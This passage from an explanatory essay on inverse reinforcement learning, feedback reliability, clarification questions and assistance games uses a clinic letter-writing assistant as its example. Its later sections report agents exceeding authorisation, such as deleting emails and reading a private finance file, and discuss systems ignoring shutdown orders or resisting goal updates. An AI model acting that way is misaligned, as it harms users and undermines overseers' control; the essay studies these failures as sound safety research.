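| Reading and one edit, β = 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Reading and three such edits, β = 1, treated as independent | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Reading, one edit at β = 1 and a survey | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The survey result in the last row is three times as likely under the goal "plainer" as under either of the other goals.

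The value of β determines how much weight to give the edit. If the clinician was choosing with reasonable care, one deletion is enough to make "shorter" the most likely goal. If she was rushing to finish before her next patient (β = 0.25), the assistant should barely change its estimate of her goal.

Three deletions seem to strongly support "shorter", but only if each is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the software was limiting letters to one page, and that she would then have made all three deletions whatever she wanted. Including that possibility lowers the probability of "shorter" from 0.89 to 0.46, with 0.35 for "plainer" and 0.19 for "fuller". More deletions in the same software would hardly help, because the page limit would explain those too. One deletion in a program without the limit would be more useful.

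Counting one edit three times has the same effect as assuming the clinician chose three times as carefully. One edit at β = 3 gives the same probabilities as three edits at β = 1, because each goal assigns the same three rewards, 2, 1 and 0, to the options in a different order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar link in one of their approximations, where β acts as a hypothetical number of observed demonstrations. An assistant that treats edits with a shared cause as independent is therefore overconfident in much the same way as one that overestimates how carefully people choose.

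Different kinds of evidence can also share a cause. If the clinic based its guidance on the same patient survey, the prior of 0.5 for "plainer" already partly reflects that survey, and the assistant shouldn't multiply by three again. Ten clinicians who all shorten their letters may have attended the same training course. A language model's assessment of an edit comes from the same training text as its prior, so the two aren't independent.

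The kind of feedback someone chooses can also be evidence of what they want. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot's path or switch it off. On one map, every available correction would have taken the robot through lava, so the person switched it off. A robot that took account of the rejected corrections became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the off switch. Similarly, if a doctor throws away a draft she could have edited, it was probably beyond repair. But some people always use the same button, and the robot's inferences became much worse when it wrongly assumed that the person had considered the alternatives.

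### Estimating the reliability of each source

Researchers have often used the same β for every kind of feedback, or left it out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether this matters in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They gave a simulated person a known goal, recorded how well the person's feedback served it, and chose the β that fitted best. They then used that β to infer goals the system didn't know. The person gave feedback by demonstrating, making comparisons and stopping a robot partway along its path.

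When the simulated people made many mistakes, the fitted β led to much better inferences than the default value of 1, and did about as well as the true β. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low, so an assistant that is unsure should choose the lower value. If a person never makes mistakes, her true goal is among the best explanations of her behaviour whatever β the system assumes, but once she makes one, the likelihood of her true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the clinic example, when a clinician who wants plainer letters carelessly deletes a paragraph, the assistant gives "plainer" a probability of 0.50 if it assumes β = 0.25, but only 0.11 if it assumes β = 3.

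Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, although the inferences were still much worse than those based on an exact model of the bias. It didn't help when the simulated people were overoptimistic. No single β described their behaviour well across different goals, so giving their feedback less weight couldn't correct its direction. The same would be true of clinicians who always leave the software's default in place.

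Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five goals. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved inferences from the demonstrations but was unnecessary for the comparisons, which were nearly perfect. The benefit was particularly large when the system could choose the kind of feedback, because a poor estimate of β also led it to request the wrong kind.

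In an experiment by Jeon and colleagues, which assumed that people answer perfectly, demonstrations were the most informative at first and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are careless, even with the same β for both. Someone demonstrating a task can choose from every possible path, including many that reveal little, whereas a system can design a comparison so that either answer is useful. A tired doctor may therefore reveal more by choosing between two carefully selected paragraphs than by writing her own.

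A clinic could estimate β by asking clinicians to edit a few letters for a stated goal, such as making them plainer. With the rewards in the example, a clinician with β = 1 would rewrite the paragraph 67% of the time, and one with β = 0.25 would do so 42% of the time. However, people may take more care over a test than over routine letters. Ghosal and colleagues also acknowledge that it can be hard to get people to adopt a goal on request, and that their method ignores how much time and effort each kind of feedback takes.

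In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of feedback on harder tasks. They simulated ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good a kind of situation is, and comparisons between such descriptions. For each type, they trained a reward model on about 10,000 examples and then used it to train agents in ten simulated environments, including walking bodies, a robot arm and motorway driving.

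Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally gave the best results, but demonstrations did best on the swimming task. In three environments, some types of feedback produced agents as good as the expert programs. In others, agents trained on any of the inferred rewards did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. No type of feedback was best everywhere, which is a reason to collect more than one.

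These results probably overstate how well descriptions work, however. A program produced the descriptions by grouping similar situations and calculating the average true reward for each group, but no doctor could put accurate numbers on 10,000 kinds of paragraph. Metz and colleagues also tested noisy feedback, but they generated every type of feedback from the same true reward. Their simulation therefore can't show whether a real person's ratings, edits and explanations all go wrong for the same reason, such as a false belief about what patients understand. They call for studies with people to measure the errors in each type of feedback.

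### When sources contradict each other

Multiplying likelihoods can give badly wrong results if one source is confident and mistaken. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe someone who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A system that learns from what she says will be confident that she prefers toast, and one that learns from what she does will be just as confident that she prefers cake. At least one of them has a bad model of her. Perhaps she only mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation.

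The clinic could face a similar conflict between its edits and its survey. The numbers here are invented.

| Goal | Likelihood of the edits | Likelihood of the survey | Posterior from equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Plainer | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Fuller | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The edits strongly favour "shorter" and the survey strongly favours "plainer", yet the calculation favours "fuller", which neither source supports. This happens because each source rules out "fuller" less firmly than it rules out the other source's favourite. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that both likelihoods are right. If the assistant's observations, taken together, are very improbable under every goal, that is a sign that at least one likelihood is wrong.

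Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend considering a broader range of possible goals when sources conflict. Suppose a person says she wants the fastest flight but has usually chosen cheap ones. She can pay $1 for a flight of nine hours, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours or $9 for one hour. Her words suggest she wants the one-hour flight, but her past choices suggest the nine-hour one. She may actually prefer a compromise between speed and price, so the system should also consider goals that favour the two middle flights.

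Their own method combines the behavior that the two rewards would produce. It simulates an agent following each reward, mixes the recorded behavior in a random proportion, and uses IRL to find a single reward that explains the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that following any reward in this range serves the person's true goal at least as well as following the worse of the two original rewards.

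The method also keeps whatever the two sources agree on. If edits and survey answers both favour naming someone to call, every goal in the range will include a name, so work can proceed on the parts of the task that aren't in dispute. But if both sources are wrong about the same thing, the method keeps the mistake. A variant also considers goals that take one feature's weight from one source and another feature's weight from the other. This protects better against errors but gives less guidance about what to do.

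In a simulated kitchen with a limited supply of flour, one reward favoured cake and the other favoured toast. The sensible action was to make dough, which both recipes need, and then stop. Both versions of the method were better than the simpler alternatives at preventing one reward from overwhelming the other, although they sometimes did nothing. The kitchen was tiny, and the method would need much more computation in a realistic setting.

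The conflict also gives a clinic reason to look for the faulty assumption. If clinicians shorten letters even though patients ask for clearer explanations, the clinicians may be short of time, or the survey may have reached only patients who struggled to read their letters. Finding either problem would be more useful than a compromise between the two sets of numbers.

### Using words to interpret behaviour

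Sources that are ambiguous alone can clarify each other. *Masked IRL* uses the example of a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee past a person, a table and a laptop. A user guides the arm along a curved path and says, "Stay away." The robot can't tell from the path alone whether she wants it to avoid the laptop, stay close to the person or simply move in curves, and her words don't specify what to stay away from. But if the path bends around the laptop, the path and the words together suggest that the robot should keep the coffee away from the laptop.

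The system first gives a language model the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. The language model looks for a clearer instruction that would explain the difference between the paths, and can return several if more than one fits. It then reads the clearer instruction and marks each of 19 numbers describing the scene with a one if it matters and a zero if it doesn't. This list of ones and zeros is the *mask*. If the laptop matters, for example, the numbers for the positions of the cup and the laptop get ones and the rest get zeros.

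Training then minimises

mismatch with the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when irrelevant numbers change

The system measures the second part by adding random noise to each irrelevant number and checking whether the reward changes. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes these changes. The same reward model works for all users because it takes the instruction as an input.

In simulation, the researchers defined 242 possible preferences, such as staying close to the table while avoiding the person's face. They measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two new paths. By this measure, the method did up to 15% better than earlier methods that used language, with up to 4.7 times less data. The earlier methods gave the instruction to the reward model but didn't use it to work out what to ignore.

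Deleting the irrelevant numbers outright, instead of penalising their use, worked well when the masks were perfect. It worked badly when a language model had made the masks, because the reward model could never recover a number that had been wrongly removed. With a penalty, strong evidence from the demonstrations can still overrule the mask. A clinic's assistant should likewise let enough edits overturn a language model's estimate of what matters.

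To test unclear instructions, the researchers left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). The language model found the right meaning 76.4% of the time. Clarifying the instruction raised the share of marked numbers that mattered from 53% to 71%, although the share of important numbers that the model marked fell from 91% to 88%. On new preferences, the full method picked the better path 21.4% more often than the earlier method did with unclear instructions. This figure is somewhat high because the researchers trained on the clarifications from the most accurate of five rounds. The test covered only six simple preferences, each about a single object.

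The method also worked on a real robot arm. Two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The gap in true reward between the chosen path and the best available path was 44.8% smaller with the learned reward than with the earlier method. With perfect masks, the gap was 59.4% smaller, so better masks would improve the results further.

This approach risks counting the same evidence twice, because the system uses the demonstration to clarify the instruction and then uses the clarified instruction to interpret the demonstration. Suppose the arm curved around the laptop only because the person was leaning over it. The language model may infer that the laptop matters, and the mask will then discourage the reward model from taking the person into account. The instruction and the demonstration will appear to agree, but only because of a single misreading. Demonstrations with the laptop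 in other places would help to expose the error.

Language models can also help apply a learned goal to situations that no demonstration covered. In an example from *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a user shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. When the robot later sees modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber, a system that relies on appearance may pack the scrubber, and one that relies on similar names may pack the toothbrush. GIFT first prompts a language model to identify a purpose, such as "pack art supplies", that distinguishes the user's demonstrations from ordinary behaviour. It then treats each new object that serves this purpose as if it were a paintbrush, so the robot can reuse its learned reward without further training.

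In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, GIFT consistently did better than systems based on appearance or wording, and it also worked on a real robot arm. But the result depends on the purpose the language model infers. If the user was setting aside painting supplies, she would want the watercolours and not the clay, but one demonstration with a paintbrush fits both purposes.

The clinic's assistant would face the same uncertainty if it saw a doctor move a blood thinner to the top of a letter. She may be putting dangerous medicines first, or new ones, or the ones patients most often forget. The assistant can list these purposes from what it has read, but it needs another letter to tell them apart, such as one for a patient who has long taken a blood thinner and has just been prescribed a harmless medicine.

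## When should the system act on its guess, ask or hold back?

The assistant could wait for a letter that shows why the doctor moved the blood thinner, or it could ask her. But asking takes her time, and a wrong guess may do little harm. Whether to ask depends on how much her answer would improve what the assistant does next, which decision theorists call the *value of information*.

### What an answer is worth

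After some reading, one edit and a survey, the assistant gave "plainer" a probability of 0.7. Suppose the right kind of letter is worth 10 and the wrong kind 0, in units that also measure the manager's time. Acting on the best guess is worth, on average,

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

If the manager told the assistant exactly what she wanted, it would always get 10. A question that reveals exactly what she wants is therefore worth asking if asking it lowers that result by less than 3.

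Suppose a wrong guess is worth −20, perhaps because the letters go straight to patients. Acting is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so the limit rises to 9. The assistant can also do nothing, which is worth 0 and would be better than acting on the guess if its confidence fell below two thirds.

Real answers are less reliable, because the manager may misread the question or reply in a hurry. Suppose the only possible goals are "plainer" and "shorter", and her answer names the right one with a fixed probability. The table shows the most trouble the assistant should accept to get that answer.

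| Chance that her answer is right | Wrong guess is worth 0 | Wrong guess costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 9 |
| 80% | 1 | 3.4 |
| 70% | 0 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

At low stakes, an answer that is right 70% of the time has no value, because even if she says "shorter", the two goals only become equally likely and the assistant can do no better than keep its first guess. At high stakes, the same answer is worth 2.1, because the assistant can hold back if she says "shorter".

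A question can reduce a system's uncertainty without improving what it does. In a letter about a sprained ankle, for example, it doesn't matter whether the manager's one-page limit is strict, but a system that chooses questions by how much they reduce its uncertainty might ask anyway. Anthropic's guidance counts needless questions as a fault. This calculation suggests that a question is needless if the burden of asking it outweighs the benefit of the answer.

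Sometimes a correction can replace a question. Suppose asking a question lowers the value of the result by 2 and correcting a wrong draft lowers it by 4. Asking first is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Writing a draft first is worth 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 8.8, because the manager only has to correct three drafts in ten. This works only if she notices the mistake while she can still undo it, which for a letter means before it is posted.

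### When the person has no ready answer

These sums assume that the manager has a goal to report. If she has never weighed clarity against length, her answer may change from week to week. The assistant could make the choice easier by showing her two letters about the same patient, one clearer but half a page longer.

In 2023, Li, Tamkin and colleagues introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), an early method for drawing out such preferences. A language model interviews the user before starting work, using open questions or invented borderline cases. The answers were often more informative than the prompts or labelled examples that users wrote themselves, and users said the questions raised points they had not anticipated. The models were much weaker than today's, but raising such points matters for vague tasks. The manager may not have thought about patients who can't read until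 the system asks about them.

The assistant could also leave the undecided parts to the manager. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that writes only the text another language model can predict with high confidence, then stops, without trying to infer the person's goal. A programmer gets help with the boilerplate and still makes the design decisions. In a discharge letter, such an assistant might fill in the patient's details and stop where the explanation of a new medicine begins. The manager could then decide how to explain the medicine, but she would get no help with the part she finds hardest.

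### Sharing a goal that only one side knows

In standard IRL, the machine only watches the person. It can't ask questions, and the person can't answer or teach it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a model that allows all of this, now usually called an *assistance game*. The person and the machine both act and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should therefore learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

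Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one example from the paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two staples, and the robot infers that she probably prefers staples by a wide margin.

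| What she makes | Her reward | What the robot makes | Reward from the robot's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By giving up 0.02, she gains about 4. Both sides do best if she makes one of each whenever her value for a paperclip is between about 0.45 and 0.55, and the robot expects this.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration on a simulated grid, using 500 random reward functions. A demonstrator who only wanted reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator who was teaching the robot also visited other good areas, and the robot did significantly better afterwards.

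Deliberate teaching is both an opportunity and a problem for IRL. A doctor who knows that the assistant is learning from her may write an unusually thorough letter to show it everything that could matter. If the assistant takes that letter for her normal practice, it will overestimate how much detail she wants, so it needs to know whether she was teaching or just working.

### Reasons to defer, and when they fail

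The value of information also gives a machine a reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that doesn't know how much an action is worth to a person. Call this value U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If the person knows U and chooses well, she will allow the action only when U is positive, so

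gain from waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from waiting is never negative. If acting has a 70% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of losing 20, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 7, so the gain is 6. A full answer was worth 9 because the assistant would also learn which letter to write instead.

The gain from waiting shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain, and people's mistakes can then outweigh it. Suppose the manager makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time. Waiting is worth 7 − 13e, so the assistant should still wait unless she is wrong more than 46% of the time. If it is 95% sure of its guess, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so it should act without waiting if she is wrong more than about 10% of the time.

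Bypassing the person is sometimes right. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But by the same reasoning, an assistant that is wrongly 95% sure would bypass a competent manager. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when people's rationality is limited, a machine has no reason to leave its off switch alone unless it is uncertain about what they want.

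A machine can become wrongly certain because its model leaves something out. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated robots that inferred a person's preferences from her orders and then decided whether to obey. With a correct model, such a robot did better than one that always obeyed, because it could correct her mistakes. When its model lacked relevant features, it obeyed too rarely and could do worse than the robot that always obeyed. When its model included irrelevant features, it obeyed more often and still did better than that robot, so a model with too many features is safer than one with too few.

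Suppose the assistant thinks that only brevity and clarity matter, and the manager tells it to keep a long reference number that the billing office needs. The number makes the letter longer and less clear, so no mixture of the two goals could explain her order, and the assistant would treat it as a mistake. To detect such gaps in the model, Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey every order for a trial period and count how many its model could have explained. If there are too many it can't explain, the robot should go on obeying.

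People most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a simple programming error can remove a system's reason to obey a shutdown order. In the paper's example, 10% of systems have a reward function with one sign reversed. These systems ignore an order to shut down because nothing the person could tell them would make shutting down look better. The resulting losses outweigh all the good that the working systems do. Forcing every system to obey the order solves the problem, but only if the system can't avoid situations in which the person is able to give it.

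Deference can also fail when nobody has made a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her assistant knows whether the code it has found is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

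| Her system | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, her best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average reward of 1. If it runs old code without waiting and leaves only modern code to her, the average is 1.75, so an assistant that maximises her reward will sometimes act without waiting for her, even though she is perfectly rational. If it could tell her which code it had, she could choose correctly every time, and the average would be 2. A clinic's assistant should therefore include in its question whatever the doctor needs to decide. For example, if it asks to remove a paragraph that contains the only mention of an allergy, and she can't see that, it should tell her.

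Garber and colleagues also found that partial communication can make the best assistant defer less, so asking a slightly better question may not help. Their model, like the original, assumes there is no penalty for consulting the person.

### An assistant that infers a building plan

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

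An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, barely helped. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. In the same test, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

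The team needed a simulated person for training and compared eight. Two were trained only to maximise reward, one of them with some randomness, much like the noisily rational model. Both built far faster than people do and predicted people's actions badly. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted well but built too slowly. The most useful simulated people combined imitation with planning towards the goal. This is evidence against relying on the noisily rational model alone, even for a task with a clear goal and a correct answer for every block.

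The team then compared AssistanceZero with two imitation-based assistants. One learned to predict a builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool does. The other also trained on recordings of an expert helper, as in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a chatbot. The table shows results with the best simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
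|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | None |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| SFT on an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also built the same house alone and with each of three helpers. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the SFT assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. AssistanceZero significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. For example, when a player broke one block of a wall that was too tall, the assistant removed the others.

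This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful helper for a complicated goal. But the assistant never asked questions and learned only from what people built, and its mistakes were easy to undo. Laidlaw and colleagues also had no RLHF baseline, because RLHF compares single responses, and it is hard to judge whether a single action, such as one step to the left, was helpful. They sketch a version for chatbots in which messages are the actions, one language model simulates the user and another evaluates whether the task was done.

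### Deciding when to ask in a conversation

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied assistance games to existing language models without further training. Their method, REVOIR, prompts a model to list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then proposes some questions, simulates the answers, and estimates how good its response would be after each one. It makes the same estimate for acting at once, including any correction the user might make. It asks a question only if asking still scores higher after subtracting a penalty for the user's time.

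In one test, an assistant had to cook meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, about the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions. Its lead over constant asking therefore came from the examples.

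In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, the simulated user could sometimes correct a wrong answer. When corrections were possible, only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections. The other methods asked more questions, although they needed them less. Ordinary reasoning agents, by contrast, seldom asked questions. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason led to fewer questions and did not consistently improve its answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model spent the extra effort polishing an answer rather than checking whether it had understood the question.

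All the users in these tests were language models, which reply patiently and have clear goals. REVOIR also plans only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because it leads to a better one.

Coding agents have trouble recognising when to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed information from the instructions in an established set of software problems, then tested whether agents noticed the gap, asked about it and used the reply. The models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), part of the cause is that training examples reward questions that read well, whether or not the answers would help. Models therefore fall back on safe, generic questions such as "Could you tell me more about what you need?", which leave the manager to work out what is missing.

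Two other projects train models on the value of an answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information most affect success on software tasks and which questions users can actually answer, then uses both findings to train a model. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) gives the assistant a numerical penalty for asking and trains it to adjust its behavior to that number. A manager could set a high penalty during a busy clinic and a low one while the assistant is learning her preferences.

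### Asking for a better demonstration

A system can ask for a demonstration instead of an answer in words. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu had a robot arm do this when it was unsure about something. The method compares how much each feature varies between a person's demonstrations. If she always holds a cup upright, she probably cares about that. If the cup's distance from a laptop varies widely, she may not mind, or she may have been too busy with the cup to pay attention. The recordings don't show which, so the robot says it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks her to demonstrate again with that in mind.

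Twelve people guided a real robot arm under three conditions: the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, showed what it had learned so far before asking, or named the feature. The inferred reward improved on average only when the robot named the feature, by 0.021 on a normalised scale. It changed by −0.018 and −0.016 in the other two conditions.

Much of that gain came from how the system used the new demonstrations. Because the robot had named a feature, the system could assume that people were attending to it, and gave that feature more weight. Without the extra weight, the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017. When the team applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature didn't reduce people's workload, and as many participants preferred watching what the robot had learned as preferred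 having it name a feature. In the study, the robot always named the right feature, which it wouldn't in practice.

A clinic could still use the idea. If a doctor's letters only sometimes include advice about diet, the assistant could ask her to edit two letters while thinking about diet. It should then treat those edits as strong evidence of what she wants her letters to say about diet, and weak evidence of what she wants in everything else.

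### Permission is a separate question

An assistant can infer a goal correctly and still not be entitled to pursue it in every way it could. Even if it were 99% sure that the manager wants plainer letters, it wouldn't be entitled to rewrite the four hundred already on file, and more evidence that she likes plain letters wouldn't change that.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed the authority users give them. In its opening example, Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list, but it also archives several threads and deletes some promotions. She loses nothing important, and the agent may have judged her wishes perfectly, but she asked only for suggestions.

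The team collected 44 documented cases of this kind and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions would overstep. The software leaves those actions possible, since being able to delete a file isn't the same as having permission to, but every task can be finished without them. The team ran four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. Rates across combinations ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3.

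| Comparison | Runs with overstepping | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% | No |
| Overstepping would or wouldn't cause direct harm | 17.9% or 20.8% | No |
| Malicious instructions or ordinary pressures | 17.6% or 23.5% | Yes |
| Agent did or didn't consult the user before finishing | 14.0% or 21.6% | Yes |

Combinations that finished more tasks overstepped about as often as the rest. Agents also overstepped when no attacker was involved. In one run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a quarterly target in its workspace. It searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps.

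Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). The odds of overstepping were about 40% lower when agents had consulted the user, after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This association may not be causal, because the tasks that prompted questions may also have been the ones where the limits were easier to see. The simulated user was also always available and refused every proposal to overstep, whereas a tired manager might approve one without reading it.

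The 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday work, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from cases in which agents had already gone too far. That probably raises the rate, but they counted only the overstepping actions listed for each task, so they may have missed others.

One way for the assistant to respect permission is to rule out everything the manager hasn't authorised, then choose the best of what remains, which always includes asking her. If it only subtracted a penalty for overstepping, a large enough expected benefit would outweigh the penalty, and the estimate of that benefit comes from an inferred goal that may be wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach to shutdown, giving safety rules priority over the task reward. It proves that maximising a single reward function can't always meet all five standard requirements for accepting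 human control in the kind of situation it considers.

The manager's instruction may be as vague about what the assistant is authorised to do as it is about her goal. If she asks it to "make our discharge letters better", it still has to work out whether it may change the template that every clinician uses. It should treat gaps about its authority differently from gaps about her goal. It can make a sensible guess about length for a draft, but if she hasn't mentioned the letters on file, it should assume that it isn't allowed to change them, and ask. She may not be able to give permission herself, because other clinicians signed those letters.

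## How much weight do researchers give inverse reinforcement learning?

An assistant that improves discharge letters has to learn what a few people want from one kind of document. Some researchers have wanted to use the same methods to teach a machine everything that people value. Opinions of IRL differ partly because people have judged it against these two aims.

### Learning one task or all human values

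*Narrow value learning* means learning enough about what someone wants to behave well in a particular task, in circumstances like those the system learned from. Learning the manager's trade-off between clarity and length is an example. *Ambitious value learning* means finding the standard by which people judge any situation, in enough detail for a very capable machine to optimise it. That standard would have to cover technologies that don't exist yet and questions on which people have no settled view. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, credit Christiano with drawing the distinction in 2015.

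Most IRL research has been narrow. In the Pittsburgh study, researchers tried to predict taxi drivers' routes, and their success is little evidence of whether IRL could run a hospital. By the same reasoning, a proof that IRL can't produce a complete statement of human values is not a reason for the clinic to avoid it.

The difference is one of degree, and some narrow lessons carry over to new situations. For instance, a system could learn that people want to stay in control of the machines they use without working out everything else they care about.

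### A machine that stays uncertain

Stuart Russell gives human behaviour a larger role than most researchers do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that people can almost never write down an objective that is complete and correct, so machines shouldn't pursue fixed objectives. He restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

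The first principle is ambitious because it covers all preferences. But Russell wants a machine that keeps receiving evidence while it works, rather than one that infers a goal once and then optimises it. If no more evidence could arrive, the machine could average the goals that are possible given its evidence and optimise the average, as in Ramachandran and Amir's proof. Doing so is a mistake if the manager may still object, as the off-switch calculation showed.

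How much Russell's third principle favours watching people depends on what counts as behaviour. In an assistance game, a person may act to teach the machine, and Jeon and colleagues treat even an instruction as a choice. If behaviour is defined that broadly, it includes answering a survey or writing a textbook, and the principle is compatible with an assistant that hardly watches anyone.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed assistance games with Russell, raised a serious objection to the off-switch argument, which can fail when a machine is confident and people make mistakes. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), he pointed out that machines become more confident as they learn. The uncertainty that protects people is therefore greatest at the start, when the machine is least capable, and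 he expects machines to lose their reason to accept control over time.

Hadfield-Menell argues that designers will always leave out things people care about, so a machine should defer to people more than its own estimates would justify. This also has a drawback, which he illustrates with Clippy, the paperclip in Microsoft Word in the 1990s. Clippy kept offering help and always went away when the user said no, but people found it so annoying that it became a joke. He expects companies to respond to that kind of failure, which could push them towards machines that defer too little.

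Russell himself lists two large gaps in his framework. It doesn't settle how to weigh the interests of several people, such as the clinic's patients and doctors when they want different letters. It also doesn't settle how to serve people whose preferences change, or how to keep a machine from changing those preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

### Good behaviour now, no plan for the far future

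Rohin Shah began his research believing the task was to infer the correct utility function, a reward function for everything people care about, and optimise it. Little more than a year later, he had abandoned that view by the time of his Future of Life Institute interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018).

Shah's main reason was that people's values fit the circumstances they live in. Many people believe everyone should have an equal vote. But if people could one day run as software, one person could decide an election by making a million copies of herself. Today's behaviour provides plenty of evidence that people support equal votes, but none about how they would want copies to be treated. A machine that optimised today's values might therefore keep a rule that its supporters would by then want to revise.

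The interviewer suggested updating the inferred function as people change. Shah saw two difficulties. A machine maximising the present function has a reason to prevent the update, because it would then stop pursuing its present goal. It may also have started long-term plans that nobody can reverse. He thought keeping the machine uncertain might help but wasn't sure.

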